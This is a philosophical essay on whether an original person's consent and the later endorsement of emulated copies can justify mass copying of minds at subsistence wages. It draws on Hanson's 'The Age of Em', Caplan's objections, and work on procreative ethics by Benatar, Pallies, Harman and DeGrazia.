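# Consent of the Original and Endorsement by Copies as a Justification for Mass Copying of Minds

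## How a mind would be copied, and who is asked

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology that would scan a person's brain and run a model of it on a computer, accurately enough that the model thinks and acts as that person would. An emulation would be software, so anyone with spare hardware could copy it, and one person who was willing to work could become a million workers. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson argued that competition among such workers would drive their pay down towards the bare cost of running them, and he worked the scenario out at length in *The Age of Em* (2016). Defenders of such a future can argue that the person who supplied the mind agreed to the copying and that the copies are glad to exist. Philosophers have long debated parts of this defence in other settings, such as whether parents can wrong a child by conceiving it, or how far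 to trust poor people who report that they are content.

### Emulations, clans and spurs

"Emulation" has a stricter meaning here than in everyday use. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines a simulation as reproducing a system's outputs by any means that work, and an emulation as reproducing them through the same internal causal steps as the original, at a chosen level of biological detail. The report's example is a language model trained on someone's diary, which may capture the writer's style and opinions very well but will probably invent a childhood memory if asked about one the diary never mentions. An emulation would have the memory or report that it didn't. The arguments about consent need this stricter meaning because they depend on the copies having the original's memories and values, including the memory of having agreed.

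Hanson's method for copying a mind (he wrote "upload" in 1994 and "em" later) requires no theory of how thought works. Researchers would need a good enough model of each small part of a brain, such as a synapse or a cell, and a scan that records the state of every part and its connections. Hanson compares this to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer can do without understanding the program. Nobody is close to doing this with a brain. When a wiring map of a male fruit fly's central nervous system appeared in 2026, and people began posting videos of virtual flies playing video games, Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explained that no one had uploaded a fly. The map gives the number of connections between neurons but not their exact strength or delay. Hanson also assumed that emulations would arrive while artificial intelligence was still less than halfway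 to human ability, which now looks unlikely. The moral question doesn't depend on that forecast, but it assumes that emulations would be conscious, since otherwise the copies would have no lives to be glad of.

To copy an emulation, an operator reads out its current state as bits, sends them to blank hardware and runs them there. At that instant, two minds exist with the same memories, habits and intentions. Given identical inputs and no errors, they would keep having identical thoughts, but their surroundings differ, so they begin to diverge at once. The mind whose state the operator read, whether biological or already emulated, is the original, and the new one is the copy. A copy can later serve as the original for further copies.

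All the copies that descend from one human original make up a clan. Hanson expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans, each known by a single name, such as "John". A clan might have billions or even trillions of members, according to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of Hanson's book. Most emulations would be spurs, copies that start with the working day, do a task that lasts perhaps an hour in their experience, and then end or retire. A spur that ends is erased, while one that retires keeps running at a very slow speed, which costs little because hardware costs rise with speed. Hanson thinks emulations would regard a spur's ending as a part of themselves that they choose not to remember, and in 1994 he likened this attitude to forgetting a party after drinking too much. The reviewer in Reason was unconvinced, since each spur would be a fully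 aware mind with its own identity.

### Why pay would fall

In Hanson's 1994 argument, an emulated contract lawyer who approves a copy whenever it could earn some minimum income keeps approving copies until the going wage for contract lawyers falls to that minimum. By then many other lawyers have lost their work, and she and her copies make up a large share of the profession. Very few people need to reason this way, because there is no natural limit on how many copies each can supply. Hanson later gave Gizmodo the components of the wage, which can be written as w = h + T/N + p. The hardware costs h to rent and run, T is the cost of training one emulation for the job, N is the number of trained copies who share that cost, and p is whatever extra it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for the job. Training that costs a million dollars adds $100,000 to what each of ten copies must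 earn, and one dollar to what each of a million must earn. With enough copies, T/N is close to zero. Competition lowers p to what the most willing emulations will accept, so h makes up most of the wage. In a passage that the economist Bryan Caplan quoted on Econlib, Hanson says this requires that enough emulations be willing to copy themselves and that they not have organised to avoid competing with one another.

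Hanson estimates that almost all wages would end up within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and supporting utilities, which is what "subsistence wage" means in this scenario. Hanson told The Jim Rutt Show that human wages have been near subsistence for most of history, but a poor emulation, unlike a poor peasant, need not go hungry or fall ill, and its virtual surroundings may be beautiful. Its wage could even fall further without changing its daily life, as in the book's chapter *Variations*, where the subsistence wage declines over time simply because computing gets cheaper. But at that wage, Hanson's emulations work most of the time, perhaps twelve hours of each day as they experience it, and have little to fall back on if the work runs out.

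### The approval procedure

Someone has to pay for the hardware, so a new copy begins with an offer. In Hanson's account, the offer typically goes to an emulation with an established role, who can approve a new copy with a new role and a new life. Before answering, she can ask about details such as the copy's intended job, home and friends. If she is inclined to agree, she may open a special view in which she writes or approves a description of all the roles that will exist after the copying. Each of the resulting minds learns which role it has only once the copying is done. Usually one of them continues the old life and the others take up the new ones.

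She cannot know in advance which of these minds she will find herself to be, so Hanson adds the condition that she should be ready and willing to take on any of the roles. This is more demanding than the test in his 1994 article, where a contract lawyer keeps her job, her spouse and her paintings while the copy starts from scratch. The lawyer agrees if she decides that the copy would consider its life "worth living", meaning better to have existed than not, and she might agree even if the copy starts out in debt for its own hardware. She only has to predict how the copy would judge its life, while the later procedure requires her to be prepared to live that life herself. A person could easily pass the 1994 test and fail the later one, by thinking that a copy would manage all right in a life she would never accept for herself.

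Her choice could be unusually well informed. Hanson points out that emulations could watch older copies of themselves in the same jobs, which would give them a good picture of what lies ahead, better than the one a law student gets.

Offers may also go to archived copies, stored states that someone wakes to consider a new role. An emulation agrees beforehand to the storage and the terms. If the woken copy declines the offer, it may retire or be erased, as previously agreed. In one way this is the most ordinary consent in the scenario, since the mind that accepts the job will also do it. But the copy may be erased if it refuses, and only an earlier self, who was not facing erasure at the time, agreed to that.

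Hanson treats the consent procedure as typical but doesn't rely on it much. He allows that many legal regimes could govern the creation of emulations, and observes that those who can veto copies would feel more ownership of their existence. Caplan, writing on Econlib (2016), expected slavery. Employers could select docile personalities, run a few dozen copies under life-or-death incentives to see how much they can do, and then threaten every other copy with horrible pain for doing less. Hanson replies that slavery is possible but that low wages remove most of the profit from it. That seems right about an owner who hopes to keep the wages, but it is a weaker reply to Caplan, whose owner wants more work out of the same hardware. If Caplan is right, the defence from consent fails because there is no consent. The philosophically interesting case is the one where everybody follows the procedure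 and something may still be wrong.

### A thousand copies

Suppose a firm asks a contract lawyer who lives comfortably to approve 1,000 copies of herself. The copies will work at subsistence wages. She asks what they will do, where and with whom, gets true answers, and agrees. The firm makes the copies and later asks them how they feel about having been created. They say they are glad to exist.

Nobody has threatened or deceived anyone, and the copies mean what they say. They are not spurs, so they expect to keep living as long as they can pay for their hardware. After the copying, 1,001 minds remember saying yes, and one of them goes home to the comfortable life. This example deliberately leaves open how well the other thousand lives go. A subsistence wage doesn't settle that question, for the reasons above, and whether the copies' gladness settles it is one of the main points in dispute.

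The example contains two kinds of agreement that are easy to confuse. The lawyer gives prior consent when she agrees, before the copying, to the making of copies on stated terms. The copies give endorsement when they approve, afterwards, of having come into existence. The lawyer consents before anyone has lived a copy's life, and by the time the copies know that life from the inside, they can regret having been created or be glad of it but can no longer refuse it. The copies also remember giving the lawyer's consent as if it were their own. Philosophers of personal identity disagree about whether it was, so a defender who tells an unhappy copy "but you agreed to this" is assuming one side of that dispute.

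Hypothetical consent is the agreement a person would have given had it been possible to ask. A surgeon relies on it when operating on an unconscious stranger. In the lawyer's case, the firm would be relying on it if it had found her in an archive and copied her without waking her, on the ground that she would surely have said yes. Someone might also claim that the copies would have agreed to their own creation. This differs from predicting that they will endorse it, which the firm can test by waiting and asking them. No later event could show directly what someone who did not yet exist would have said, and some philosophers doubt that the question makes sense.

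A clan can also approve copies through a standing policy. Say the thousand copies do well and the firm wants 50,000 more. Going back to the lawyer for each batch is slow, so her clan adopts a rule that approves any offer above a certain wage on certain conditions. Hanson suggested a similar arrangement in 1994, in which some families of copies would centralise decisions about how many copies to make, so that no member was free to make more on its own. He reasoned that a family that had paid for expensive training would want to control the price of its labour. Central control can authorise copies as well as restrict them, and for spurs, whose tasks last an hour, it is hard to see how anything else would be practical. As a form of agreement, such a policy is more like a law than a promise, because most of those who live under it joined the clan by being created under it, and some of them might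 have voted against it.

### What the agreement is supposed to justify

A person who says that the copying is "all right because everyone agreed" could be making any of three claims.

One claim is that the copying wrongs nobody, meaning that no particular person has a legitimate complaint. The lawyer would have one if the firm had stolen her stored state, and her prior consent is the natural answer to it. It is much less clear whether her consent also answers a complaint from a copy. The copy's own endorsement seems to be better evidence that the copy has no complaint, though a person can be glad to be alive and still resent how somebody treated her.

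Another claim is that the copying is permissible, though people often treat the two claims as the same. An act can be impermissible even if nobody complains of it. If a copy sincerely forgave an experimenter for running it through a day of agony, most of us would still think the experimenter should not have done it. An act may also wrong someone a little and still be permissible, such as breaking a promise to a friend when the alternative was leaving an injured stranger by the road.

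The last is that the outcome is good, or at least better than if the firm had made no copies. Consent does not directly affect this. If a thief copies the lawyer without asking and the thousand copies flourish, someone who counts only how lives go will rank that outcome above one in which a scrupulous firm makes a thousand copies with dreary lives. Endorsement matters here as evidence of the copies' welfare. Hanson uses it in roughly this way when he cites the number of creatures who find their lives worth living as a point in the scenario's favour. The strength of this evidence depends partly on how the creatures who answer were selected, since clans that turn such offers down leave few copies to ask.

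The outcome also affects people outside the clan. The other contract lawyers made no copies and their pay has collapsed, but no one asks them at any step of the procedure.

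## The view that a copy's endorsement shows its life is worth living

Hanson wrote *The Age of Em* mainly as a forecast. In the *Introduction* he aims to predict what will happen rather than what should, and most of what he writes about the copies' gladness is part of that forecast. He expects them to love their jobs and to feel more grateful to exist than we do, and he concludes that to most of them "it seems good to be an em". A reader could accept these predictions and still find the prospect horrible, because they are only about what the copies will think. In the 1994 article, Hanson also predicts that most emulations would value life "even when life is hard or short", because fast copying would let evolution reshape human values.

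Hanson also evaluates the scenario, though sparingly. Late in the book, in *Choices*, he says that whether it is good or bad depends on the criteria. He cites a study in which people judging possible futures for 2050 cared mainly about how warm and moral the inhabitants would be, and rather little about pleasure, poverty or disease. He thinks the emulation world does well by that standard. He thinks it also does well by the utilitarian standard of how many creatures find their lives worth living, since productive people are happier. When someone in an online discussion pressed him to compare the scenario with life now, he answered that it would add trillions of emulations with lives worth living to the billions of humans who would exist anyway, and that this sounded good to him.

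The wording of those two evaluations differs between how many creatures *find* their lives worth living and how many *have* lives worth living. The first is a fact about the creatures' beliefs and the second about their welfare, so Hanson needs an argument that connects the two.

### Two, five and 4.9

On Econlib (2016), Caplan asked Hanson to rate three things on a scale from 0 for hell to 10 for paradise: the Earth as it is, the age of em as the book describes it, and the same age if it ended in human extinction within a year. Hanson repeated that he was writing as an expert on facts and not on values. He then adjusted the questions, taking Caplan to be asking about the value of the entire future, with 0 as the worst case and 10 as the best. He gave a 2 to a future in which humans carry on without any AI until they die out naturally, and a 5 to one that reaches the emulation stage with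 a decent chance of continuing further. He lowered the 5 to 4.9 if biological humans went extinct a year later.

Much of Hanson's 5 may come from whatever follows the emulations, so it reveals little about how good he thinks a copy's life would be, and the 2 is not a rating of our lives either. The ratings are more informative about biological humans, whose extinction would cancel one thirtieth of the gain from reaching the emulation stage. Caplan replied on Econlib that human extinction would be the worst thing that ever happened, and that even infinitely many emulations would not mitigate it. Hanson answered in the comments that a fall from 5.0 to 4.9 is a huge harm if the total value of the future is huge. That is arithmetically correct, but it also makes the quality of the copies' lives very important, because an enormous number of bad lives would count against the scenario.

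### The case from the lives of the poor

Hanson's case is strongest when it starts from people who have actually lived. For many generations, people living near subsistence were often hungry, cold or ill, and most of them chose to go on living. Economists call this kind of evidence revealed preference, because they infer what people want from what they choose. In *Is Life Worth Living?*, an episode of Minds Almost Meeting, the podcast he hosts with the philosopher Agnes Callard, Hanson adds that people also choose how much life to have. Someone facing a very painful death may choose to die sooner to avoid the worst part, while someone expecting healthy years would regret losing them. So the choice seems to depend on what the coming time will be like, as it should if it is good evidence.

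Poor emulations would be spared all of that and physical pain. In a passage that Caplan quotes in his Econlib review of the book, Hanson adds that most emulations would be poor together, so poverty would not lower their status as it does in a rich society. Most of their jobs would be at least modestly challenging, and they could count on a comfortable retirement. Their hours would be long, but Hanson points out in *Caplan on Age of Em* that men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850. If those men's lives were worth living despite the hours and the diseases of the time, it is hard to see why long hours alone would make an emulation's life not worth living.

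Many readers will still feel that a copy's life would be worthless. Hanson's advice to them appears in *Superintelligence 18*, a post for an online reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Parents sometimes disown a child who refuses to fight in a war or who works for a cigarette company. Hanson thinks they should first study the child's life closely and ask whether patriotism or opposition to smoking is one of their own core values or just an opinion they picked up along the way. He asks us to do the same before we reject our descendants, by finding out what they enjoy and take pride in and listening to their criticisms of us. Foragers despised the farmers who lived next to them, and farmers despised industrial life. Hanson does not promise that studying our descendants this way will change anyone's mind, and says he could not confidently call a reader wrong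 for still wanting to disown the emulations afterwards.

This is good advice about whom to listen to, but the copies may be biased. Hanson opens the book with Herodotus's remark that everyone believes their own customs are the best. He is warning readers not to trust their feeling of superiority, but if Herodotus is right, the emulations will approve of their own customs too, whatever those are like. A defender should therefore claim only that copies can be good judges of whether their own lives are worth having, even if they are poor judges of whether their era is better than ours, because they know their own lives from the inside and we don't.

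Put as premises, the argument runs like this:

1. Most copies would sincerely endorse their lives.
2. Whoever lives a life is the best judge of whether it is worth living, so sincere endorsement is strong evidence that it is.
3. So most copies would probably have lives worth living.
4. Adding lives worth living makes an outcome better, if it does not make other people's lives much worse.
5. So making the copies would probably make the outcome better.

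In this argument, a copy's endorsement is only evidence of its welfare and is not supposed to make its life good. A doctor can rightly rely on a patient's report that the pain has gone, though the report didn't relieve it. The conclusion is only about the outcome, so it doesn't establish that the firm may copy anyone.

The claim that more such lives make an outcome better is itself controversial. Hanson argued to a critic that anyone who thinks hard lives are not worth living must wish that most humans in history had never existed. The critic replied that he would have preferred those people to have better lives, rather than for there to be more of them. That preference is compatible with thinking their lives were worth living.

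### Caplan on the quality of the lives

Caplan argues in his review that Hanson overstates how well emulations would live, even on Hanson's own terms, because owners could use pain to make copies work harder. Caplan predicts slavery for the same reason. Hanson wrote that employers today almost never use pain, which suggests that it motivates advanced work poorly. Caplan replies that employers avoid it because free workers would quit. In Stalin's Soviet Union, where workers could not quit, even the nuclear scientists feared execution, and Caplan thinks the fear motivated them powerfully.

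Hanson replies that threats of pain seem to help only with the most routine and physical labour. He thinks the best analogy for emulations is the few hundred most productive people in the world today, and he doubts anybody thinks torture would make them more productive in the long run. His argument is fairly convincing for a lawyer or an engineer, but less so for a spur whose hour-long task leaves little room for initiative.

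But if Caplan is right, copies would work under threat of torture. They would presumably say, if they could speak freely, that their lives were dreadful, and an argument that relies on their endorsement would then count those lives as bad. His objection is therefore a reason to expect less endorsement and to check that nobody is forcing it, but not a reason to distrust endorsement that is free and sincere. Caplan and Hanson also disagree about whether creators would choose minds too docile to complain. That dispute, which Hanson reviews in *Caplan Debate Status*, does affect how much weight the copies' endorsement deserves.

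Caplan also objects to the comfort Hanson draws from history. He thinks middle-class American parents who were told that their child would earn a subsistence wage would feel worse if they also heard that almost every human and animal that ever lived had the same fate. Hanson answered that calling this fact worth remembering is different from telling people not to worry, and that it isn't his job to make readers like the age of em. He could have added that the parents are comparing the child's future with the comfortable one they had hoped for, so they could be appalled by the difference and still not wish that the child had never been born. Caplan's example does show that a life can be worth living and still be one that no parent would choose for a child.

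Bostrom is more cautious than either of them. *Superintelligence 18* summarises his book as saying that it isn't obvious whether emulations would be happy working all the time. The relevant considerations include selection for people who like work, the absence of injuries, and whether happiness helps people work harder. In the comments on the post, one participant argued that emulations who cared about luxurious surroundings would lose out to those who thought only about the job. Hanson agreed that the surroundings must not distract people too much, but thought they could still be luxurious. He may be right, but a copy who has stopped noticing its luxurious surroundings gets very little from them.

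### What a copy is reporting on

Even a comfortable and truthful copy may be describing something other than the life it was created to live. Hanson predicts in the *Introduction* that most emulations will work hard most of the time and will soon end or retire, but will remember a good deal of recent leisure and a long history of success. If an hour-old spur says its life is good, it can tell us whether that hour is going well, but almost all its other evidence comes from the original's life before the copying.

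The same applies for a while to the lawyer's thousand copies. If the firm asks them on their first morning whether they are glad to exist, it will mostly learn how the lawyer's life has been going. If people know their own lives best, a copy's answer should count for more as the copy lives more of its own life, so the firm should wait a few years and ask again.

Part of the gladness may also come from the agreement. Hanson expects emulations to feel grateful partly because they remember agreeing to the purpose they were made for. Suppose two copies do identical work in identical surroundings, but only one remembers having agreed. If she is gladder, the memory is the cause, and her extra gladness is not evidence about the work. The memory may well make her life better, since resentment is unpleasant. But a defender who cites both the consent and the gladness as independent support partly counts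 the same thing twice.

Hanson also mentions that instead of trying to cure depressed or lovesick emulations, someone may revert them to versions saved before the trouble began. This would affect their answers about whether their lives are worth living, because an emulation asked the next day would feel fine and have no memory of the bad month, even though a conscious mind had lived through it.

### Worth continuing and worth starting

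Caplan trusts endorsement by biological humans. In 2011, on Econlib, he defended having children against the philosopher David Benatar, who holds that coming into existence is always a serious harm. Caplan wrote that almost everyone says they are glad to be alive, and that their behaviour confirms it because adults can end their lives and very few do.

Several commenters thought he had made suicide sound too easy. One cited American figures for 2001, 30,622 suicides and about 400,000 emergency-room visits for self-inflicted injury, and mentioned the grief that a suicide causes family and friends. Another, who wrote as Sister Y, pointed out that dismissing suicides as bad judgment on a bad day makes the rarity of suicide weaker evidence that people have weighed up their lives and found them good.

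An emulation's decision to go on living might be better evidence that its life is worth living than a human's would be. Hanson expects that emulations will usually have a right to suicide, and that they will fear the end of one copy much less than we fear death. If a copy can lawfully end its life and isn't very afraid to, its decision to continue is more likely to reflect what it thinks of its life.

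Callard doubts that choosing to stay alive shows much about whether a life is worth living. People cling to marriages and jobs that make them miserable because they can't imagine letting go, and she suspects that our attachment to life is the largest example of this bias towards what we already have. Hanson replied on Minds Almost Meeting that people also end relationships too soon and that, as he reads the research, they don't lean either way on average. He said the obvious interpretation of people's terror of dying is that they don't want to die.

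Hanson also said that a person could coherently want to keep living a life full of pain. That seems true, and it protects his argument from the objection that people suffer a great deal. But it weakens the connection between wanting to go on and welfare. If the quality of a life depends on how it feels, some people want to continue lives that are going badly. His inference is safest if a life goes well to the extent that people get what they want, and much less safe if it goes well to the extent that they enjoy it.

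Benatar answers arguments like Caplan's by saying that "a life worth living" can mean either a life worth continuing or a life worth starting, a distinction he draws in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006). Most people think that lacking a limb is nowhere near bad enough to make a life worth ending, but many of them would think it better not to create someone who will lack one. We ask for a stronger reason to end a life than to refrain from starting one, because a person who already exists has plans and attachments to lose. Some lives may therefore be good enough to continue but not good enough to start. Benatar thinks every life is too bad to start, but his distinction does not depend on that.

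In an online discussion of Hanson's scenario, a translator in her fifties said she could not tell whether the good in her life so far outweighed the bad, partly because she remembered the bad much better, especially the embarrassing parts. If someone proposed to create another of her to live the same life, she would ask why on earth they would want to. Yet she had no intention of dying. She had a husband and a cat, and a holiday to look forward to. Another participant knew several people who did not think their lives were worth living but stayed alive to make the world better. It would be wrong to infer from their staying alive that they were glad to have been created.

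A copy that chooses to go on living therefore gives us evidence that its life is worth continuing. Endorsement, as approval of having been created, at least addresses the right question, which is whether the life was worth starting. But the copy answers after acquiring a life it doesn't want to lose, and may find it hard to keep the two questions apart. Callard mentions a distinction of the philosopher Bernard Williams that could help. We want some things, such as food and a warm room, only given that we are going to exist. Williams used the term "ground projects" for the things that give us a reason to exist at all. A copy who is glad of her wages because they pay for her hardware wants them only because she exists. If she is glad she was created because she loves the law, as Hanson predicts she will, that is better evidence that her life was worth starting.

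Unlike a human, a copy can also consider whether to go on at the very start of its life, because it begins as an adult. By the time a person can consider this, a good part of the life is over. In a copy's first minute, the life it could choose to continue is the whole life that the firm has just started. If it knew what was coming and still wanted to go on, it would be close to judging that the life was worth starting. The two judgments would not be quite the same, because the copy inherits the original's attachments and whatever fear of ending the original had.

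### Wanting another copy

In an online exchange about whether emulations' lives would be good, one participant granted that wanting to live is imperfect evidence and suggested that a better test is whether emulations want more copies of themselves and want to run faster. The request for another copy is more interesting because it is a request for a new life to begin. Fear of death doesn't explain it, since the emulation will go on existing whether or not it is copied.

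Callard proposed a similar test for humans, which is to look at whether they choose to have children rather than whether they carry on living. Having children, she said, is a choice about a life they are not already involved in. Hanson agreed that the questions are related but pointed out that people can predict their own future lives much better than a child's. Emulations face almost none of this trade-off, because a copy who has done a job for ten years can decide whether to start another life in the same job, for someone with her own tastes and temperament.

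But a copy might approve a new copy for reasons unrelated to its welfare. Her clan may need the income. She may also not care, and a participant in the reading group thought it would be easy to find egoists who don't identify with their copies and would agree to almost anything on their behalf. Her approval is much better evidence if she has to meet Hanson's condition of being willing to take on any of the resulting roles, because then she has to want the life for herself. William Eliot, who joined Hanson and Callard on the podcast, worried that even a sincere answer might be inaccurate, since the emulation would be deciding under the same influences that make all of us cling to life. Hanson asked where people could look to find out what they want, if not inside themselves, and Eliot admitted he had no answer.

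Suppose the firm waits ten years and then asks the lawyer's copies both questions. Nine hundred say they are glad to be alive, but only a hundred would be willing to start another life like the one they have had. If the firm had asked only the first question, it would have counted 900 successes. The answers to the second would suggest that most of those 900 have the translator's attitude to their lives, and the firm would need to know why before making more copies.

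## The view that expected approval can permit creating a bad life

Hanson treats a copy's endorsement as evidence that its life is worth living, so his argument fails if the life is in fact bad for the copy. The philosopher Daniel Pallies argues in *Pessimism and Procreation* (2023) that parents may create even a child who will be worse off for existing, if they have good reason to expect that the child will approve of having come into existence. Pallies writes only about human parents, but if he is right about them, a firm might be able to defend copying the lawyer without first showing that the copies' lives are good.

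Pallies starts from what he calls the pessimistic hypothesis, that all or most of us would be better off if we had never existed. He doesn't try to prove it, but he thinks the leading theories of welfare leave it open. If welfare is the balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience, few people can say with confidence whether their own balance is positive, since it includes every small discomfort of every day. If welfare is getting what we want, it would be rather surprising if we usually got it. If welfare includes more goods, such as knowledge and achievement, it also includes the corresponding bads, and most of us fail more often than we succeed. Pallies thinks that even if the hypothesis is true, it doesn't follow that we should stop having children, though many people would conclude that it does.

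### The meteor shower

In his main example, which doesn't involve creating anyone, you are watching a meteor shower alone at night and would like company. Your father is asleep and has been unwell. If you wake him, his headache and nausea will get worse and last longer, but you know him well enough to be confident he will be glad you did, even though he will know he needed the sleep.

Pallies stipulates that if your father sleeps, the two of you will watch an equally beautiful sunrise over coffee, so the shared memory doesn't make up for the headache, and waking him leaves him worse off overall. He may still be glad you woke him, perhaps because he didn't want you to be lonely, or simply because he treasures that particular night. People often approve of things that are not in their own interest, and Pallies thinks it would be a little paternalistic to say that your father's approval counts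 for nothing against his welfare.

Pallies describes the case in terms of reasons and defeaters, where a defeater is a fact that weakens or cancels the force of a reason. The harm to your father is a reason not to wake him, and it would normally outweigh your wish for company. Your justified belief that he will approve is a defeater for that reason, and can weaken it enough that you may wake him. Pallies draws this as a diagram, but a formula also works. Let H be the strength of the reason against waking him, R the strength of your reason for doing it, and d the fraction of H that his expected approval removes. You may wake him if (1 − d)H is not clearly greater than R. If H is 10, R is 3 and d is 0.8, the reason against waking him falls to 2, so you may wake him. His approval weakens the reason against waking him without increasing R or making him any less ill.

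Pallies asks whether the person will approve, not whether they would or should have agreed beforehand. The argument therefore does not appeal to hypothetical consent, which Seana Shiffrin and Asheel Singh have criticised as a defence of having children.

### When approval does not help

If you have no good grounds for expecting your father to approve, some philosophers would say that waking him is wrong. Others, who think that only his actual approval matters, could still call it irresponsible. Pallies leaves this open, since either verdict would count against parents, and argues that many parents do have good grounds. He cites a compilation of surveys of 1.3 million people in 51 countries, most of whom said they were at least moderately satisfied with their lives. He also cites studies in which more than 15 per cent of American adolescents, and about 4 per cent of adults, had seriously considered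 suicide in the past year. He compares a parent's confidence to a hiker's confidence of finishing a hard route, which is justified only if the hiker has prepared and conditions are decent.

The harm might also be too great. If waking your father would give him a week-long migraine and days without sleep, H might be 100, and the 20 left over would easily outweigh your wish for company. Pallies thinks that more serious approval removes more of the reason against causing harm. A man for whom the night sky has almost religious significance can license more harm than a man with a passing whim. This favors parents, because people care about their own existence about as seriously as anything, and their friendships and achievements depend on it. A life of pure agony would still be too bad to start, and Pallies points out that the parents should also doubt whether anyone living it would approve.

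Finally, something may defeat the approval itself. Your father might approve only because he doesn't know that losing sleep is bad for him, or his approval might be inappropriate, for example because he loathes himself and is pleased to suffer. In either case d falls to about zero and the full reason against waking him returns. Pallies considers this the hardest problem for parents, because evolution has probably made us approve of our lives however they go. Benatar also worries that we judge our own lives unreliably, as does Marsh (2014) in *Quality of Life Assessments, Cognitive Reliability, and Procreative Responsibility*.

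### Biased beliefs and biased approval

Pallies replies that bias discredits beliefs more than it discredits approval. Suppose you watch your daughter compete in gymnastics. You believe her routine was the best, and you also approve of it more strongly than of any other. Your bias is a problem for the belief, which may well be false. But approval can't be false, so there is nothing wrong with approving most strongly of her routine unless your approval depends on the biased belief.

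Pallies then applies this to whole lives in a case he calls Cradle Swap. In it, someone nearly switched you with another baby at birth. In the life you would have had, your hobbies would have been more fulfilling, your achievements greater, and your friends and family a little cooler and kinder. Nobody else would have been worse off. Pallies does not wish that the swap had happened, and expects most readers to feel the same. His preference comes from his attachment to the people and projects he actually has, not from a factual mistake, since he accepts that the other life would have been better for him.

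Pallies draws here on Camil Golub's *Personal Value, Biographical Identity, and Retrospective Attitudes* (2019). Golub thinks he would have had a better life if his parents had left Romania for France when he was a child, but he doesn't regret that they stayed. He explains this partly by his attachments, such as those to his spouse and philosophy, and partly by what he calls biographical identity, the events and experiences that made him who he is. Biographical identity helps explain how someone can affirm a childhood of hardship without thinking the hardship was good.

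Pallies argues that if you can reasonably prefer your actual life to a better one, you can reasonably prefer it to not existing, even if not existing would have been better for you. This seems to me the weakest step, because most people who decline to swap their life for a better one assume that both lives are good.

 

Golub suggests that there may be a minimum level of goodness below which nobody can reasonably affirm a life. Pallies also accepts a limit but sets it much lower, at lives that are massively worse than not existing. He could answer Golub that if pessimism is true, our lives are already bad and we affirm them anyway. But people who believed their lives were bad might give a different answer about the swap.

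Pallies also has to show that people would keep approving of their existence if they learned that it was bad for them. In his analogy, someone learns that a friend rescued five people from a murderer by killing an innocent person, and whether they still approve of the rescue depends on whether they think such killings can be right. Similarly, people who learned that existence was bad for them would have no obvious reason to stop approving of it if they also learned that it is fine to approve of things that are bad for you. Pallies admits that whether they would keep approving is an empirical question.

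### Gladness as evidence

Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires*, asks when later gladness can justify a present choice. In one example, she is deciding whether to spend the evening working on a paper or seeing a film. She knows she will be glad tomorrow if she works, and concludes that she should. A fourteen-year-old could use the same seemingly sensible reasoning to conclude that she should have a baby now, since she will love the child and be glad she had it. Harman thinks the girl's later gladness would be entirely reasonable, but that her reasoning is still bad. The girl doesn't yet love any such child, so a preference that will be reasonable later is not reasonable now.

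Harman concludes that expected gladness is a defeasible reason to *believe* that one should do something. It usually indicates that the choice is for the best, but it doesn't make the choice right. It stops being good evidence when it comes from attachment to someone, or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. So the attachments that Pallies thinks make approval reasonable also make it poor evidence on Harman's view. Both can be right, because an attitude may deserve respect even if it is poor evidence about which choice is best.

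Pallies disagrees with Harman about how approval counts, although he presents her view as one about reasons for acting. Suppose your father will be equally glad whether you wake him or not. If his gladness is a reason for each option, the two reasons cancel out, the harm to his health from waking him breaks the tie, and you should let him sleep. If his gladness is only a defeater, it weakens your reason not to wake him without giving you a reason to let him sleep, so you may wake him. Pallies finds this second verdict, which is his own, more plausible. It is not obviously right, since a considerate person might well let her father sleep, which would please him equally and not make him ill.

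The disagreement matters much more for copying, because nobody will ever be glad that the firm did not create them. If a copy's future gladness were a reason to create it, a firm that could make a million glad copies would have a million such reasons. On Pallies's view, the copies' gladness gives the firm no reason to create any of them.

### Endorsement as part of a good life

In *Is it wrong to impose the harms of human life?*, David DeGrazia (2010) replies to Benatar with a stronger claim for endorsement, that valuing your life and what you do in it helps make them valuable for you. He thinks a few central desires, such as having a family or a decent career, can matter more than any number of wishes to be slightly warmer. DeGrazia accepts that people overrate their lives, but he thinks there are limits to how wrong they can be, and he calls overruling nearly everyone who is glad to exist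 "value theory paternalism".

If DeGrazia is right, a copy who wholeheartedly endorses her life is less likely to have a bad one, so the situation Pallies describes would be rarer. A defender of copying could use either argument, but could not easily apply both to the same copy, because DeGrazia's gives a reason to think her life is good and Pallies's is needed only if her life is bad.

DeGrazia doesn't think a child's endorsement settles whether its parents acted permissibly. In *A reply to critics of Creation Ethics* (2015), he says that would-be parents must generally be able to expect that all their child's basic needs will be met. He allows some exceptions when circumstances beyond the parents' control, such as slavery, would prevent this, because it seems unfair to forbid victims of injustice to have children. These exceptions would hardly cover the firm, even if competition sets its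 copies' wages, because the firm profits from that competition.

### The thousand copies

Suppose the lives of the lawyer's thousand copies will be somewhat worse for them than not existing, but they will still approve of having been created. Pallies doesn't discuss such a case, so what follows applies his argument to it.

The firm can predict approval better than parents can, because it knows the copies share the lawyer's temperament and it can poll earlier copies in the same jobs. In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (2015), Harman discusses the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses to the value of parenthood because they are thinking of how glad they are that their children exist. Copies might be unreliable witnesses to the value of their lives for a similar reason. But the firm is only trying to predict whether new copies will approve, and gladness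 that comes from attachment still counts. By approval, Pallies means the opposite of wishing that things had gone otherwise, so the firm should ask earlier copies whether they wish it had never made them, not just whether they want to go on living.

Predicted approval is harder to rely on when there are many copies. Parents who are 99 per cent sure that their child will approve take a small risk. A firm that is 99 per cent sure about each of a thousand copies should expect ten, on average, to wish they had never existed. If the copies' attitudes were independent, the chance that all of them would approve would be about one in 23,000. But the copies share a temperament, so probably either many would disapprove or hardly any would. Pallies considers one child at a time and doesn't say what a creator owes to a group in which some people will almost certainly disapprove.

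Copies who come to love their work and their colleagues could approve as seriously as any human does. On Pallies's view, their approval would permit causing them a good deal of tiredness and tedium, but not a day of agony.

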